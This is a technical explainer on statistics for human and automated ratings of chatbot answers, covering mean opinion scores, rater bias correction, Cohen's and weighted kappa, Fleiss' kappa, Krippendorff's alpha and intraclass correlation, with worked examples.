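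The students could use fractions on every scale, so someone working from 0 to 5 could still give a 3.7. The experiment shows the effect of changing the numbers at the ends of the scale, but it doesn't test whether five whole grades are too few. A high ICC on each scale also doesn't mean that the scales are interchangeable. A group could be perfectly consistent on both scales and still give the same answers an average of 4 on the 0–5 scale and 7 on the 0–10 scale.

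### Strict and lenient raters

*Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) describes a simple way to adjust for strict and lenient raters. It compares each of a person's ratings with the average that everyone else gave the same sample, and takes the mean of those differences as that person's bias:

$$b_j = \frac{1}{S_j}\sum_{s}\left(r_{s,j} - \hat{M}_{s,j}\right)$$

Here r_{s,j} is rater j's score for sample s, M̂_{s,j} is the average of the other raters' scores for that sample, and S_j is the number of samples rater j scored. Researchers subtract the bias from each of rater j's scores and then compute the MOS as usual.

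In the table of ten answers, A's bias is −0.10, while B and C have +0.05 each. A looks slightly harsh only because of Answer 9, where A spotted an error. Without that answer, A's bias would be +0.11. The method treats the specialist's justified low grade as a habit of strictness and adds a tenth of a point to all of A's ratings.

The correction is most useful when different people rate different answers, because it keeps an answer from losing points for having a strict rater. It does not make separate studies comparable, since it measures each person against the rest of the panel and cannot detect a panel that is strict as a whole. In the earlier example, replacing B with a stricter person lowered the MOS from 3.77 to 3.43. That person's bias would be −0.95, A's would be +0.40 and C's +0.55. These add up to zero, so the corrected MOS would still be 3.43.

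*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a more complete method, the many-facet Rasch model, for ratings of summaries on several criteria:

$$\log\frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives the higher of two neighboring grades, such as a 4 instead of a 3. On the right, θ_i is the quality of summary i, ρ_r is the strictness of rater r, δ_d is how hard it is to score well on criterion d, and τ_c is how hard it is to get from grade c to the next one up. If one rater is one unit stricter than another, the stricter rater's odds of giving the higher grade are about 2.7 times lower. Each step between grades has its own τ, so the steps need not be equal.

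This model still needs some overlap between raters. If lenient people rated one chatbot and strict people rated another, with no raters or answers in common, there would be no way to tell whether a difference in scores came from the raters' strictness or the quality of the answers.

The same caution applies when the raters are language models. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted Rasch models to nine language models' ratings of hate speech and found that they differed systematically from people in strictness and in how they used the scale. A MOS from an automated grader is therefore no more comparable with one from people than the scores from two human studies are with each other.

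### The question put to raters

Researchers often use "MOS" for answers to quite different questions. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) points out that papers commonly use "MOS test" for tests of both a voice's naturalness and its quality, although the two should follow different protocols.

*Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (Huang, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the question can affect ratings. The researchers asked 191 people who care for children to rate GPT-4o's answers to questions about childhood infections. They had GPT-4o answer each of 40 questions in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each participant saw three questions with two answers to each, for a total of 1,146 evaluations. Participants rated their satisfaction with eight qualities of each answer, and their overall satisfaction,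 from 1 to 5.

The average was 4.07 for credibility and 3.77 for empathy. The same people rated the same answers in the same session, so a gap of this size can come solely from which quality people are asked to rate. The highest average for any quality was 4.26. Empathy scored lowest mainly because people disagreed about whether they wanted it. Some liked a chatbot to acknowledge their worry, and others found this artificial or patronizing.

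Before seeing any answers, the participants had also said how important each quality was to them. More than 80% considered accuracy and credibility of high or very high importance, and empathy came last. Huang and colleagues then estimated how strongly each quality was associated with overall satisfaction when the other ratings stayed the same. They report this as an odds ratio, the factor by which each extra point for a quality multiplies the odds of a higher overall rating, so a ratio of 1 means no association.

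| Quality | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.53 | 1.95–3.27 |
| Thoroughness (depth of detail) | 2.15 | 1.69–2.73 |
| Accuracy, as caregivers perceived it | 1.81 | 1.38–2.36 |
| Readability and style | 1.75 | 1.43–2.13 |
| Credibility | 1.52 | 1.19–1.94 |
| Empathy and warmth | 1.48 | 1.27–1.72 |
| Comprehensiveness (breadth of coverage) | 1.05 | 0.82–1.33 |

Usefulness had the strongest association, and style mattered about as much as perceived accuracy, even though caregivers had ranked style near the bottom. Many of the intervals overlap, so the exact order is uncertain. The results for thoroughness and comprehensiveness are also harder to interpret, because a model can attribute part of one rating's effect to the other when the two tend to rise and fall together.

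When raters score only "overall quality", each decides how much accuracy, usefulness and presentation count. The MOS may then depend heavily on whether an answer seems useful and well presented, and laypeople can easily miss errors in a fluent answer. Scores for "accuracy" would measure something else, even with the same chatbot and raters.

### What raters expect

Ratings also depend on what people have heard about a chatbot. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 people and six language models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each participant first read a web page giving a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants read about the model they would actually use. Another third, the "oversold" group, read about a more capable model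 from the same family, so a person using GPT-3.5 might see a page about GPT-5. The "undersold" group read about a less capable one.

Everyone then did three tasks with the chatbot. They tried to reproduce a picture using an image generator, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and invented funny acronyms. Both before and after the tasks, they filled in one questionnaire on how useful and easy to use the model was (from 1 to 5) and another on how intelligent it seemed (from 1 to 7).

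Before the tasks, the oversold group rated the model 4.21 on average for usefulness and ease of use, and the undersold group rated it 3.96, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. For intelligence, the averages were 5.46 and 4.79, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. Working with the model narrowed both gaps but did not close them. The quality of the finished work depended on the model's real capability, and the description had no detectable effect on it.

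Morabito and colleagues also looked at what predicted a change in each person's opinion. The figures below are standardized, so 0.47 means that a predictor one standard deviation higher went with an opinion change 0.47 standard deviations higher.

| Predictor | Usefulness and ease of use | Perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
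| Growth in the person's confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The two figures for quality are not statistically significant, while the other four are. This supports the main claim, that opinions followed expectations more closely than performance, but the contrast may be exaggerated. GPT-5 graded the finished work, and its grades correlated at only about 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. Noisy grades make any link with performance look weaker than it is. Also, the same people gave both the opinions and the reports of met expectations, so some association between the two is unsurprising.

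The paper's description of the procedure also places the first questionnaires before the web page. If that order is correct, the page could not have caused the early gap between the groups. The description is probably wrong, since the rest of the paper assumes that people had seen the page first.

Participants in this study rated a whole experience with a chatbot, so the effect on ratings of single written answers could be smaller. Hiding the chatbot's name from raters is an easy precaution when they only read finished answers. Morabito and colleagues recommend either this or measuring people's expectations and accounting for them. They warn that hiding the name works only if raters cannot recognize the model from its writing.

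### Whether anyone would notice the difference

Even a real difference in MOS may be too small for users to notice. Laboratories in Belgium, the United Kingdom and the United States showed 91 people pairs of photographs of the same scene, taken with different cameras, and asked which had the higher quality. The photographs already had MOS values from an online study. The gap in MOS had to be about 0.47 (often quoted as 0.46) before 75% of people chose the photograph with the higher score. That is the percentage expected if half the people saw the difference and the rest guessed, since guesses would be right half the time.

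By that measure, many people would not notice the 0.3-point difference between 3.8 and 4.1. But the threshold is only a rough average, even for photographs. In one pair with a gap of 0.31, 98% of people chose the higher-scoring picture, while in another with a gap of 0.40, only 16% did, perhaps because the original scores were wrong. In *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score and Just Noticeable Difference* (2026), Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues were still investigating how MOS relates to the smallest difference viewers can see in video.

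There is little reason to expect the same figure for text. People can take in two photographs of one scene almost at a glance, but they have to read and remember two answers, which may differ in length, tone, content and correctness. A point of MOS also represents a larger difference in quality in some tests than in others, because raters spread their scores to fill the scale. For technical answers, a difference that raters don't notice can still matter. For example, two replies about a medicine could have the same MOS although one gives the wrong dose.

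### What to publish with a score

ITU's P.800.2 has separate clauses on reporting scores from people and scores predicted by software. For a chatbot study, readers need the exact question raters answered, the numbers and labels on the scale, and a description of the other systems in the test. They also need to know how the researchers chose the questions for the chatbot, who the raters were, which answers each rater scored, and whether the raters knew which chatbot wrote each answer. The score should come with the number of ratings in each grade, an interval that allows for repeated ratings of the same answer, and an account of any ratings the researchers adjusted or removed.

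To find out whether a chatbot with a mean score of 4.1 is better than one with a 3.8, researchers would have to give both the same questions and have the same people rate all the answers in one test, with the chatbots' names hidden.

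## Cohen's kappa for two raters

### Percentage agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give the same grade. In the table of ten answers, A and B gave the same grade to Answers 1, 2, 5, 7 and 10, so their observed agreement, or percentage agreement, is 5/10 = 0.50.

This figure includes grades that match by chance, as some would even if neither rater had read the answers. If two raters each give a 4 to 80% of answers and a 5 to the other 20%, entirely at random, they will both give a 4 to 64% of answers (0.8 × 0.8) and both give a 5 to 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They will therefore agree on 68%. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text from the University of York, gives an example in which two observers whose ratings are unrelated also agree on 68% of cases, which does not look much worse than another pair's 80%. It concludes that the percentage "tells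 us nothing at all". That goes a little far, since the percentage does show how often the raters gave the same grade, but it can't show whether they were responding to the answers.

Jacob Cohen, a psychologist at New York University, proposed kappa in a 1960 paper, *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*. Kappa corrects the measured agreement between two raters by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce.

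### Working out kappa

Let p_o be the observed agreement and p_e the chance agreement. Chance alone would give the raters p_e, so the most they could add to it is 1 − p_e. They actually added p_o − p_e. Kappa is the second amount as a share of the first:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Cohen calculated chance agreement from how often each rater gave each grade. A gave a 5 to 30% of answers and B gave a 5 to 20%. If they had rated independently, both would have given a 5 to 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of answers. The table repeats this for each grade. Its last column, used later, shows the smaller of the two raters' shares, which is the largest share of answers to which both could have given that grade.

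| Grade | A's share | B's share | Both, by chance | Both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.8 |

Chance agreement is 0.29, so kappa is (0.50 − 0.29)/(1 − 0.29) = 0.21/0.71 = 0.30. A and B achieved about 30% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

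The chance agreement of 0.29 is the average agreement we would get if we shuffled B's ten grades among the answers at random. It doesn't mean that A and B guessed on 29% of the answers. The calculation also takes as given how often each rater gave each grade, although A probably gave so many high grades because most of the answers were good. This is one reason why kappa can be low when nearly all the items belong in the same category, a problem that a later section covers.

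An earlier index by Scott (1955) defines chance agreement differently from Cohen's kappa. It assumes that both raters use the grades in the same proportions, as Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) explain in *Beyond kappa*, a review of agreement measures. Pooling A's and B's grades to fit this assumption gives a chance agreement of 0.30 and a coefficient of 0.29, so the choice of definition hardly matters for this pair. It matters more when one rater is much stricter than the other.

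### One, zero and below zero

Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on every item, 0 when they agree exactly as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that. If A and B had used the same grades in the same proportions but never matched on an answer, kappa would be −0.29/0.71 = −0.41. Kappa can be −1 only if both raters split the items evenly between the same two categories and always disagree. Small negative values usually come from chance in a small sample, but a clearly negative kappa may mean that one rater has read the scale in reverse.

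Kappa is undefined when both raters give every item the same single grade, because observed and chance agreement are then both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), for example, which tests language models on extracting the reasoning from court judgments, both annotators gave every legal issue they rated a 5 on one criterion.

A and B could not have reached a kappa of 1 without changing how often they used each grade. A gave three 5s and B gave only two, so they could agree on at most two 5s. The last column of the table adds up to 0.80, so the highest possible kappa is (0.80 − 0.29)/0.71 = 0.72.

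Some researchers compare kappa with this maximum. A and B reached 0.30 out of a possible 0.72, or about 41% of it. This percentage is useful alongside kappa but would be a poor replacement for it, because it leaves out any disagreement that comes from one rater being stricter. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this kind of disagreement should count. Banerjee and colleagues cite one critic who objects that kappa mixes differences in strictness with differences in how the raters rank the items. They also cite Zwick, who thought researchers should study differences in how raters use the categories to find out whether those differences are important or just random error. Printing the two columns of shares next to kappa would let readers study these differences.

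### Partial credit for near misses

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally, whether the raters chose 4 and 5 or 1 and 5. That suits categories with no order, such as reasons for rejecting an answer, but it throws away information on a five-point scale. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit. Researchers assign a penalty to each possible pair of grades, and the coefficient compares the average penalty with the average expected by chance:

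$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average observed penalty}}{\text{average penalty expected by chance}}$$

If every disagreement has a penalty of 1, weighted kappa is the same as ordinary kappa. With linear weights, the penalty is the number of points between the two grades. With quadratic weights, it is that number squared, so grades three points apart have a penalty of 9. Researchers usually divide the penalties by the largest one to keep them between 0 and 1, but the divisor cancels out and kappa doesn't change. *Analysis of the Weighted Kappa and Its Maximum with Markov Moves* (Rapallo, 2022) traces the linear weights to a 1971 paper by Cicchetti and Allison and the quadratic weights to a 1973 paper by Fleiss and Cohen.

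As before, the expected penalty depends on how often each rater gives each score. A gives 30% of answers a 5 and B gives 10% a 2, so by chance 3% of answers would get that combination. The two scores are three points apart, so this combination adds 0.03 × 3 = 0.09 to the expected linear penalty and 0.03 × 9 = 0.27 to the quadratic one. Adding up all the combinations gives the figures in the table below, which also includes A and C, the specialist and the layperson.

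| Version | A and B: observed | A and B: by chance | A and B: kappa | A and C: observed | A and C: by chance | A and C: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Linear | 0.50 | 1.16 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 1.26 | 0.44 |
| Quadratic | 0.50 | 2.38 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 2.78 | 0.53 |

The same ten pairs of grades from A and B therefore have a kappa of 0.30, 0.57 or 0.79, depending on the version. All five of their disagreements were by one point, and one squared is one, so the observed penalty is 0.50 in each version. The expected penalty grows from each version to the next because random pairs of grades would often be two or three points apart. Warrens (2012) proved in *Cohen's quadratically weighted kappa is higher than linearly weighted kappa for tridiagonal agreement tables* that the three versions always come in this order when the raters never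 differ by more than one point and the scale has at least three grades. He notes that real tables are often close to this pattern. In one of his examples, two observers rated the disability of 100 patients on a six-point scale, and kappa was 0.78 with linear weights and 0.91 with quadratic weights.

Quadratic weights penalize large disagreements more heavily than small ones. By ordinary kappa, the specialist (A) agrees very slightly better with the layperson (C) than with B, but with quadratic weights A agrees much better with B. Nearly all of this difference is due to Answer 9, the fluent one with the technical error, which A rated 1 and C rated 4. It accounts for 9 of the 13 penalty points between A and C. Without it, their quadratic kappa would be 0.80.

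### What the weights assume

With quadratic weights, a four-point disagreement counts as much as sixteen one-point disagreements, while with linear weights it counts as much as four. Either could be reasonable, but choosing between them requires a judgment about how serious each kind of disagreement is, which can't be calculated.

Both also assume equal steps between grades, as averaging does, so a disagreement between 5 and 4 has the same penalty as one between 3 and 2. Cohen's method does not require equal steps. Banerjee and colleagues give an example from psychiatry, where a clinician would consider confusing neurosis with psychosis more serious than confusing neurosis with a personality disorder. A chatbot study could likewise set a larger penalty for any disagreement about whether an answer is safe to act on. The researchers would have to choose the penalties before collecting the ratings,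 since otherwise they could pick whichever set gave the best figure.

Linear and quadratic weights each have a theoretical argument in their favor. Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, shows that linear kappa is a weighted average of the kappas found by cutting the scale in two at each possible point. For A and B, kappa is 0.74 for whether an answer is excellent, 0.52 for whether it is at least good, 0.62 for whether it is at least fair, and 0 for whether it is better than bad. Weighting each of these by its denominator gives an average of 0.57, the linear kappa. Quadratic kappa is equivalent, under certain conditions, to an intraclass correlation, the measure in the next section.

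Quadratic kappa can also stay the same when raters agree more often. Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, constructed two sets of sixty ratings on a five-point scale. The raters never gave the same grade in the first set, but agreed on 57% of the items in the second, mostly by both choosing the middle grade. Quadratic kappa was 0 for both sets, while linear kappa rose from −0.13 to 0.26. This happens when one rater uses the grades symmetrically around the middle of the scale. Extra agreements on the middle grade then reduce the observed and expected penalties in the same proportion, so quadratic kappa does not change. Warrens recommends linear weights for reporting a single figure.

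His exact result does not apply to A and B, whose grades are mostly high, but their ratings show a related effect, in which more exact matches do not always raise quadratic kappa. Suppose they had each used every grade as often as they did but matched on eight answers, the most possible, instead of five. The other two pairs of grades would at best be 5 with 4 and 1 with 3, which add up to five penalty points, the same as now, so quadratic kappa would still be 0.79. With seven matches and three one-point misses, it would be 0.87, the highest value possible given how often each rater used each grade. Rapallo found the same effect in data from two psychiatrists who rated the severity of depression in 129 patients. The arrangement with the highest quadratic kappa, 0.69, had 102 exact matches, although 109 were possible.

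Warrens's objection is strongest for readers who care about exact agreement. Quadratic kappa has some appeal for technical answers because it penalizes large disagreements heavily, such as a 1 against a 4, and grades are likely to differ this much when one rater misses an error. But a paper should not report it alone, since it can be high even when the raters seldom give the same grade.

### Which kappa a paper means

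If a paper reports "a kappa of 0.6" for ratings on an ordered scale without naming the version of kappa, readers can't tell whether the raters often chose exactly the same grade or seldom did but were usually close.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems once they are in use, shows how much kappa can depend on the weighting. A second rater checked seven of the author's ratings of how ready various technical safeguards were. The two agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, which the paper calls moderate, and 0.74 with quadratic weights, which it calls substantial. *From Judgments to Issues* reports smaller gaps between linear and quadratic kappa, with values of 0.40 and 0.48 for one criterion and 0.64 and 0.74 for another.

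Readers can sometimes guess the version of kappa from the field. The review *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) found that quadratic kappa was the most common measure. The next most common was Pearson's correlation, which does not measure agreement. If a model always gave one point less than a teacher, the correlation would be perfect even though the two never gave the same grade.

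*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which compares how language models and people judge responsibility and blame, reports exact agreement (86.8% over 8,800 questions) along with unweighted, linear and quadratic kappa. These figures fit on one line and let a reader tell whether the annotators were mostly one step apart or far apart when they disagreed.

### The interval around kappa

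Like a MOS, kappa would come out differently with another set of answers. Cohen's papers included formulas for its standard error, but they were wrong. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, with Cohen himself as a co-author, explained that the derivations had relied on contradictory assumptions and generally made the uncertainty look too large. Their corrected formula for the variance of unweighted kappa is

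$$\frac{\sum_i p_{ii}\left[(1-p_e)-(a_i+b_i)(1-p_o)\right]^2+(1-p_o)^2\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}(b_i+a_j)^2-(p_op_e-2p_e+p_o)^2}{N(1-p_e)^4}$$

Here p_{ij} is the share of items that the first rater graded i and the second graded j, a_i and b_i are the shares of items that the first and second rater, respectively, graded i, and N is the number of items. The standard error is the square root of the result.

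For A and B, the three parts of the numerator are 0.0626, 0.0283 and 0.0042. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 0.0866, and dividing by 10 × 0.71⁴ gives a variance of 0.034. The standard error is 0.18, and going 1.96 standard errors either side of kappa gives a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.66. Cohen's original formula gives an interval from −0.14 to 0.73.

So the ten answers are compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to quite strong agreement. Kappa would also have been 0.44 rather than 0.30 if B had given just one answer, Answer 3, a 5 instead of a 4. *Beyond Training* similarly notes that changing one of its seven ratings would move the weighted kappa by about 0.13.

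The interval narrows slowly as the number of answers grows. If A and B rated 100 answers with the same pattern of grades, the interval would run from 0.18 to 0.41. They would need about 130 answers to narrow it to 0.1 on either side of kappa. In the worked example by Fleiss and colleagues, which has 200 cases and a kappa of 0.43, the interval still runs from 0.32 to 0.53.

A similar formula for quadratic kappa gives an interval from 0.62 to 0.96 for A and B, but it is only an approximation for large samples. Banerjee and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that an interval for weighted kappa requires a sample of at least 16 times the square of the number of categories, or 400 answers for a five-point scale. They call this "inordinately large in most cases". With few items, the formula can produce limits above 1. In *cohen.kappa*, the manual page for a widely used statistics program, Revelle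 advises setting such limits to 1 and notes that the real uncertainty is not symmetric.

The bootstrap is an alternative that does not assume symmetry. It draws ten answers at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, keeps each answer's two grades together and recalculates kappa. One possible draw is Answers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10, with a kappa of 0.52. Another is 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9 and 10, with a kappa of 0.09. A computer repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. Within that range, A and B match exactly on two to eight of the ten answers, so this method can't give a precise estimate either.

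*Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) used 2,000 such draws to find intervals for the agreement between human examiners. The paper acknowledges as a weakness that it drew each marking criterion separately, although several criteria applied to the same student's answer. As with the thirty ratings in the table, treating related scores as independent usually makes an interval too narrow. Drawing whole answers with all their scores would avoid this.

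Neither method accounts for the choice of raters. The interval for A and B describes how well those two people might agree on other answers, not how well A would agree with someone else. Quadratic kappa was 0.79 for A and B but 0.53 for A and C.

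## Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and intraclass correlation for several raters

One way to measure agreement among three raters is to calculate Cohen's kappa for each of the three pairs and average the results. In the table of ten answers, kappa is 0.30 for A and B, 0.31 for A and C, and −0.14 for B and C, who gave the same grade only to Answers 2 and 7. The average is 0.15. This method gets unwieldy with many raters, since ten people form 45 pairs, and it does not work when each answer has its own set of raters. Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation (ICC) each give one figure for the whole group.

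### Fleiss' kappa

Joseph Fleiss published his kappa coefficient in 1971. Like Cohen's kappa, it divides the observed agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, but it requires only the number of raters who gave each grade to each answer.

The calculation starts with the agreement on a single answer, which is the share of pairs of raters who gave it the same grade. If n people rate each answer and n_{ij} of them give answer i the grade j, this share is

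$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

All three pairs match on Answers 2 and 7, so P is 1 for both. Answer 5 has the grades 4, 4 and 5, so one pair out of three matches and P is 1/3. P is also 1/3 for Answers 1, 3, 6, 8 and 10. Answers 4 and 9 each have three different grades, so P is 0. The observed agreement is the average of P over the ten answers, (2 × 1 + 6 × 1/3 + 2 × 0)/10 = 0.40.

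For chance agreement, Fleiss pooled everyone's ratings. The thirty ratings contain one 1, four 2s, four 3s, thirteen 4s and eight 5s. If two raters each drew a grade at random in these proportions, the probability that they would match is the sum of the squared shares:

$$P_e = \frac{1^2+4^2+4^2+13^2+8^2}{30^2} = \frac{266}{900} = 0.296$$

Fleiss' kappa is therefore (0.40 − 0.296)/(1 − 0.296) = 0.15.

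The calculation does not depend on who gave which grade. The three people who rate Answer 1 can be different from the three who rate Answer 2, as long as every answer has the same number of ratings. This suits crowd work, in which each person usually rates only a small batch.

Fleiss' kappa also ignores the order of the grades, so a 4 against a 5 counts as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Suppose C had given Answer 5 a 1 instead of a 5. The answer's grades would be 4, 4 and 1, but one pair out of three would still match, so the observed agreement would still be 0.40. Chance agreement would fall slightly because the pooled grades would be more spread out, and kappa would rise from 0.15 to 0.16. Fleiss' kappa is a poor choice for a five-point scale because it can rise even when a rater moves two points further from the others.

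### Scott's pi

The name "Fleiss' kappa" is misleading because the statistic generalizes Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, as Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) point out in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*. Scott's pi, introduced in 1955, calculates chance agreement from both raters' pooled grades, while Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own distribution of grades. With two raters, Fleiss' formula gives Scott's pi.

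Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa are almost equal for A and B, but they differ more when one rater is stricter. If B had graded every answer one point lower, A and B would match on three answers. They would seldom use the same grades, so Cohen's chance agreement would be only 0.16 and kappa would be 0.17. Scott's chance agreement, which is calculated from the pooled grades, would be 0.235, and pi would be 0.08.

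Hayes and Krippendorff object to Cohen's kappa because it corrects less for chance agreement when raters use the scale differently, and so penalizes raters for agreeing on how common each grade is. Their objection matters when the ratings go into a Mean Opinion Score, because a stricter rater lowers the average. It matters less if the researchers only want to know whether two people respond to the same features of an answer.

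### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff, who studied how researchers classify the content of news and other media, took the opposite approach and measured disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the ratings had nothing to do with the answers. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they disagree as much as expected by chance. It can be negative when they disagree systematically.

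Researchers choose how to measure the distance between two grades. With nominal distances, any two different grades are equally far apart. With interval distances, the distance is the squared difference between the grades. This assumes that the steps between adjacent grades are equal, as the MOS does.

Each answer in the table has three pairs of ratings, which makes thirty pairs in all. The squared differences within these pairs add up to 32, so the observed disagreement is 32/30 = 1.07. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference across all 435 possible pairs of the thirty ratings, whichever answers they belong to, and it equals 2.44. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.07/2.44 = 0.56.

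Answer 9, with its grades of 1, 2 and 4, contributes 14 of the 32 points. Without it, alpha would rise from 0.56 to 0.64, while Fleiss' kappa would rise only from 0.15 to 0.18. With the imaginary change to Answer 5, where C gives it a 1, alpha would fall from 0.56 to 0.43, as it should.

With nominal distances, alpha for the ten answers is 0.18, close to Fleiss' kappa. The two differ slightly because Fleiss' chance calculation, unlike Krippendorff's, allows a rating to pair with itself, which slightly inflates chance agreement. They converge as the number of ratings grows.

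For two raters with no missing ratings, nominal alpha approaches Scott's pi in large samples, as Hayes and Krippendorff explain. James (2026) incorrectly writes in *Counting on Consensus*, a recent guide to agreement measures, that alpha in this case is mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa. For A and B, nominal alpha is 0.32, Cohen's kappa is 0.30 and Scott's pi is 0.29. These are close because A and B are about equally strict. If B were one point stricter, nominal alpha would be 0.13 and Cohen's kappa 0.17, and collecting more answers would not eliminate the difference.

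### Ordinal distances

Someone who doubts that the steps on the scale are equal can use alpha with ordinal distances. The distance between two grades is the number of ratings that lie between them, plus half of the ratings at each of the two grades. In the table, the distance from 4 to 5 is half of thirteen plus half of eight, or 10.5. The distance from 1 to 2 is 2.5, because hardly anyone used those grades. Krippendorff squares these distances as well.

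Ordinal alpha for the ten answers is 0.61, a little higher than interval alpha. The increase is not necessarily good news, because ordinal distances give less weight to the gap between 1 and 4 that separates the specialist from the layperson on Answer 9. The ordinal distance between those scores is 15, which when squared is about twice the penalty for a 4 against a 5, compared with nine times for interval distances. Answer 9 therefore makes up 44% of the observed disagreement with interval distances but only 24% with ordinal ones, and dropping it would raise ordinal alpha only to 0.64.

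When most answers are good, ordinal alpha shrinks the distances at the bottom of the scale, where raters put the answers with serious errors. That may be acceptable for a study of style, but interval distances seem safer for technical answers, even though they rest on an untested assumption.

The two versions do not always rank in this order. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated how strong a political challenger looked in newspaper articles, from 0 (a sure loser) to 3 (a likely winner). Alpha was 0.48 with nominal distances and 0.76 with both ordinal and interval distances, because most disagreements were by a single grade. In a smaller example of Krippendorff's, the nominal, ordinal and interval values were 0.74, 0.82 and 0.85.

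### Missing ratings

Alpha also works when some raters skip some answers. An answer with only two ratings still supplies one pair, and the formula weights each answer by how many ratings it has. An answer with a single rating drops out, since there is nothing to compare it with. In Krippendorff's smaller example, four people could have given 48 ratings of twelve items but gave 41. One of those was the only rating of its item, so the calculation used the other 40.

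This is convenient for studies that divide the work among raters, as the German clinical study did. But the formula cannot correct for why a rating is missing. Suppose C, the layperson, had felt unsure about Answer 9 and left it blank. Its remaining grades would be 1 and 2, and alpha for the whole table would rise from 0.56 to 0.73, even though the raters were no better at judging technical answers. If raters tend to skip the answers they find hard, alpha will be too high, so researchers who report it should also report which ratings are missing and why.

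Alpha has no simple formula for its confidence interval, so Hayes and Krippendorff use the bootstrap. For the newspaper articles, their interval around 0.76 ran from 0.71 to 0.81. They drew pairs of ratings at random, but up to ten pairs came from the same article, so the interval is probably too narrow.

### The intraclass correlation

The ICC starts from the variance of the ratings and divides it by source. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, set out three components for a study in which everyone rates everything. Some of the variance comes from real differences between items, some from differences in how strict the raters are, and the rest from raters differing about particular items, along with random error. The ICC for a single rater is the share that comes from the items:

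$$\text{ICC}_{\text{single}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

Researchers estimate the components with an analysis of variance, which computes a "mean square" for each source of variation. In the table, the mean square is 2.744 for answers, 0.033 for raters and 0.589 for the residual. The residual component equals its mean square. The component for answers is (2.744 − 0.589)/3 = 0.719, where 3 is the number of raters, and the component for raters is (0.033 − 0.589)/10 = −0.056, where 10 is the number of answers. The single-rater ICC is therefore 0.719/(0.719 − 0.056 + 0.589) = 0.57.

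A real variance cannot be negative. The estimate of −0.056 is negative because the three raters' averages (3.7, 3.8 and 3.8) are closer together than random variation would normally leave them. Some programs replace a negative estimate with zero, which makes the ICC 0.55.

The ICC of 0.57 is close to the interval alpha of 0.56 because both compare squared differences within answers with the spread of all the ratings. Hayes and Krippendorff note that interval alpha for two raters corresponds to an early form of the ICC. Similarly, Banerjee and colleagues explain that treating the categories as numbers and computing an ICC gives the same result as Scott's index, a member of the kappa family.

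With only ten answers, the ICC is very uncertain. *Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) provides a formula for this design, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.86.

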